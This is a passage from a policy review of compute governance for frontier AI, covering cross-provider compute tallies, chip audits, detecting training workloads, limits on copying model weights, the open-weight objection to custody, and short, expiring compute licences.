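| C | 150 AMD MI325Xs | 3.14 million | 26% |
| Total | 570 chips | 12.21 million | 102% |

According to Holland & Knight, the November rule counts separate sites together only if they operate as a single pooled resource, so it might not combine these three rentals.

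Whoever kept a shared total would also have to identify customers by their ultimate owner, or two subsidiaries of the same company would count as two customers. They would have to avoid counting resold chips twice. If a reseller rented 1,000 chips and rented 600 of them to a start-up, both contracts would cover those 600. A limit on total FLOP would need a running total over months, so that a customer who changed providers didn't start again from zero.

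Providers, chip suppliers or a government agency could keep this total. Providers could pool their records, but they compete with one another and may violate antitrust law by doing so. Chip suppliers now have to ask foreign data centres about their customer checks, but each supplier knows only about the sites it supplies. A government agency seems better placed, because it can compel every provider to report and can include companies that own their chips. Providers could send the agency each customer's permit number, TPP and rental dates, and it could reply with the customer's remaining allowance without naming the other providers.

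A national agency would still miss compute rented abroad. Belfield proposes an international AI agency to monitor national rules, backed by an agreement barring countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. Access to chips would give governments a reason to join. Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build.

Companies that own their data centres would be reporting on themselves, so someone would have to check their figures. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about what it is computing. If a company were secretly using one in ten of the chips it had declared idle, 30 challenges would reach at least one of them about 96% of the time:

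1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

### Telling training from other work

The total amount of compute a customer used does not show what it was used for. Enforcing rules that apply only to training requires a way to distinguish training from other work, ideally without reading the customer's files.

Ansari reports that software trained on records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the chips' cores and memory were. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a job is spread across providers, so Ansari rates the method as ready only where customers cooperate.

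Even 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 50 of them training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each type. It would correctly flag about 48 training runs and wrongly flag about 48 other jobs. The provider could resolve many of the false alarms by asking the customer, but it could not treat a flag as proof.

Power use is an even rougher guide to whether a computer is training an AI model. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A climate simulation could use as much. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as training.

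Electricity use is also a poor way to detect small clusters. Sheppard notes that BIS guidance from May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. It now takes only 758 H100s to exceed the TPP limit, and those chips draw about half a megawatt, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Power monitoring is better suited to finding a large undeclared data centre than to checking what a declared one is doing.

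Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from running it. Goemans and colleagues write that developers have put more resources into post-training since late 2024. In reinforcement learning, a common post-training method, the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A cluster doing this may spend much of its time running the model, so its power and network use could look like those of an ordinary chatbot service.

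### The growing importance of running models

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a second review, argues that compute rules focus too heavily on training, since models can gain abilities afterward. Developers can also compress some abilities into models small enough for consumer hardware. The EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's non-statutory approach all use training compute as a trigger, and none limits the compute used to run a model.

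To illustrate the loophole, Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it used enough extra computation on each question. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they held, a developer could reach the same ability while training at 1% of a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

A training threshold would also miss most harmful uses of a finished model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. A billion tokens, enough text for several thousand books, would take:

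10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 0.002% of 10^26. At the useful speed assumed in the earlier examples, it would take about 1,400 chip-hours and cost $2,800 at $2 per chip-hour. The cost could be higher because running a model often uses chips less efficiently than training does, or lower because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Either way, the customer's use would be far too small to trigger checks designed for training.

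Customer checks are also harder to apply to running models than to training them. A company that trains a large model is identifiable and commits to a long job, whereas a service that runs models receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. Monitoring these requests intrudes more on privacy than recording the size of a training run, because the requests may show what individual people are asking.

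Ansari's ratings in both reviews are judgements. For the second review, another person independently rated seven of the 20 methods, gave the same rating as Ansari on five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

### How model weights move

The size of the weights file depends on the number of parameters and how precisely each is stored. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit line carries 10 billion bits a second, and a byte is eight bits, so copying the whole file would take about 27 minutes:

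2 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds

Moving 758 H100s would be far more conspicuous. They would fill 95 eight-chip servers. If each server weighed about 130 kilograms, the load would exceed 12 tonnes. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the chips alone would cost about $23 million. The recipient would need a building with enough power and cooling, and a shipment abroad would have to pass through customs.

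A custodian could slow the copying of model weights by limiting how much data leaves its building. Text takes up little space, so a model that produced a billion tokens a day would send out only about 4 gigabytes. If the custodian capped outgoing data at that amount, a thief who used the entire allowance would still need 500 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights. The cap would suit a dangerous model with a few vetted users. It would be nearly useless for a public chatbot that produced a trillion tokens a day, because it would have to allow about 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the weights.

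Taking inventory does not reveal a theft of weights either. An inspector could discover that 758 of the 10,000 chips in a warehouse were missing by counting them, but copying the weights would leave the original file in place with the same fingerprint. The tests described earlier can show that a custodian still has a file, but not whether anyone else has a copy. An inspector would have to look for signs of copying, such as records of who opened the file and how much data left the building. A skilled thief might alter those records.

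No court or regulator can reverse a leak of model weights, because a court can order one company to delete its copy but cannot find every other copy. Casper and colleagues identify tracing a model's origin as an open research problem. Better tracing methods might show that a suspicious model came from stolen weights, but investigators would have to find the model first, and the methods would not recover the weights.

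### The open-weight objection

Critics of custody can argue that it protects weights that will soon have a public equivalent. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 6 to 12 months, so the gap has narrowed if the estimates are comparable.

On this view, if a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability in May. The custodian's keys, customer checks and inspections would not apply to the downloaded model. The user could switch off any filter and train away the remaining safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards.

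Extra computing time may narrow the gap further. Goemans and colleagues describe a technique that let Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-4B takes up about 8 gigabytes, small enough for many personal computers. By 2026 o3-mini was no longer near the frontier, but the example suggests that someone with an open model need not wait for a larger one to be published.

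Custody would burden honest customers. A custodian that took 30 days to approve a hospital's request would use up about a quarter of the four-month lead. Some customers would switch to open models to avoid the wait, so fewer people would use monitored models. Custody would also restrict the benefits of open models. The release of DeepSeek R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

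Supporters of custody reply that a delay is worth having. In four months, software companies could use the closed model to find and fix many flaws before attackers had an equally capable one, which was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can act. A company can often fix a web service within days, but a hospital may take years to replace a vulnerable medical device, and four months is little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

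The four-month figure is also an estimate of general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread sooner or later. Developers might remove some skills before they publish a model. Casper and colleagues report that filtering the training data can significantly reduce what a model knows about dangerous biology, and that one method used less than 1% of the training compute. Another attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. If filtering worked reliably, open models could match closed ones in general ability without the most dangerous skills, although a user with the right data could still try to add them.

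Supporters can also point out that the most capable open models still need a lot of compute to run. Renting the 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 would cost about $3,000 a day, and the provider could check the customer's identity. But 64 H100s have about 1 million TPP, which is 8% of the November limit. A government that wanted to control a single copy would have to check much smaller customers than it does now, which would intrude more on privacy. Models will also probably need less hardware for the same ability as developers compress them.

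The objection rules out custody as a permanent barrier. It is weaker against using custody temporarily to restrict abilities that no open model has yet, especially where defenders can act quickly.

### Changing the rules to fit the assets

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a licence that covers only possession would miss much of the danger. A licence would also have to cover who runs the model, on which machines and for what purpose. Similarly, under the November rule, a change in the use of chips in foreign data centres can already require a licence.

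Controlling use is difficult if the company running the model is dishonest. In the second review, Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 methods use technology already in commercial use, but rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Encrypted custody would not solve this if the state could read the weights from its own chips. A very dangerous model should therefore run only where independent inspectors can visit. To limit the loss of privacy, regulators could require close monitoring only for models that had shown a dangerous ability in tests.

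Permissions to use compute should be short, because a provider cannot undo past use. The right length depends on the size of the cluster. Suppose a regulator wants checks at least once every 10^24 FLOP. At the same useful speed, 10,000 H100s would need a new permission about every three days, while 758 would need one about every 38 days:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

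A compute provider could enforce this with customer accounts that expire. Enforcing it on chips that a company owns would take longer. In one offline-licensing design that Ansari describes, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features in a similar way. H100s can also count their own operations, but the counters were built for finding faults. The chip's built-in software can access them, so a dishonest owner might alter the results. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

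Each renewal would also be a chance to update the customer's total across providers. If permissions lasted three days, a customer could exceed its allowance for at most three days before the next provider to renew found out. Without regular renewals, the total would be only as recent as the last report.

Thresholds need regular revision too, as Egan and Heim proposed for training. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has stayed the same while frontier training compute has kept growing. The Act allows changes to the threshold but includes no formula for them.

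While training thresholds may have to rise, thresholds for running models may have to fall as smaller clusters become more capable, so the two uses need separate limits. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which could help set the limit for running models. For example, a group with $100,000 could rent about 69 chips for a month at $2 an hour each, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3. A regulator worried about what such a group could do would need customer checks to start below 69 chips, or at least to apply to rentals that run models capable of it.

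Custody of a closed model's weights should also end once an open model has the same dangerous ability, because locking them up then mostly inconveniences lawful users. A regulator could review each model every few months and release it from custody if testers find an open equivalent, while keeping the ordinary protections against theft.
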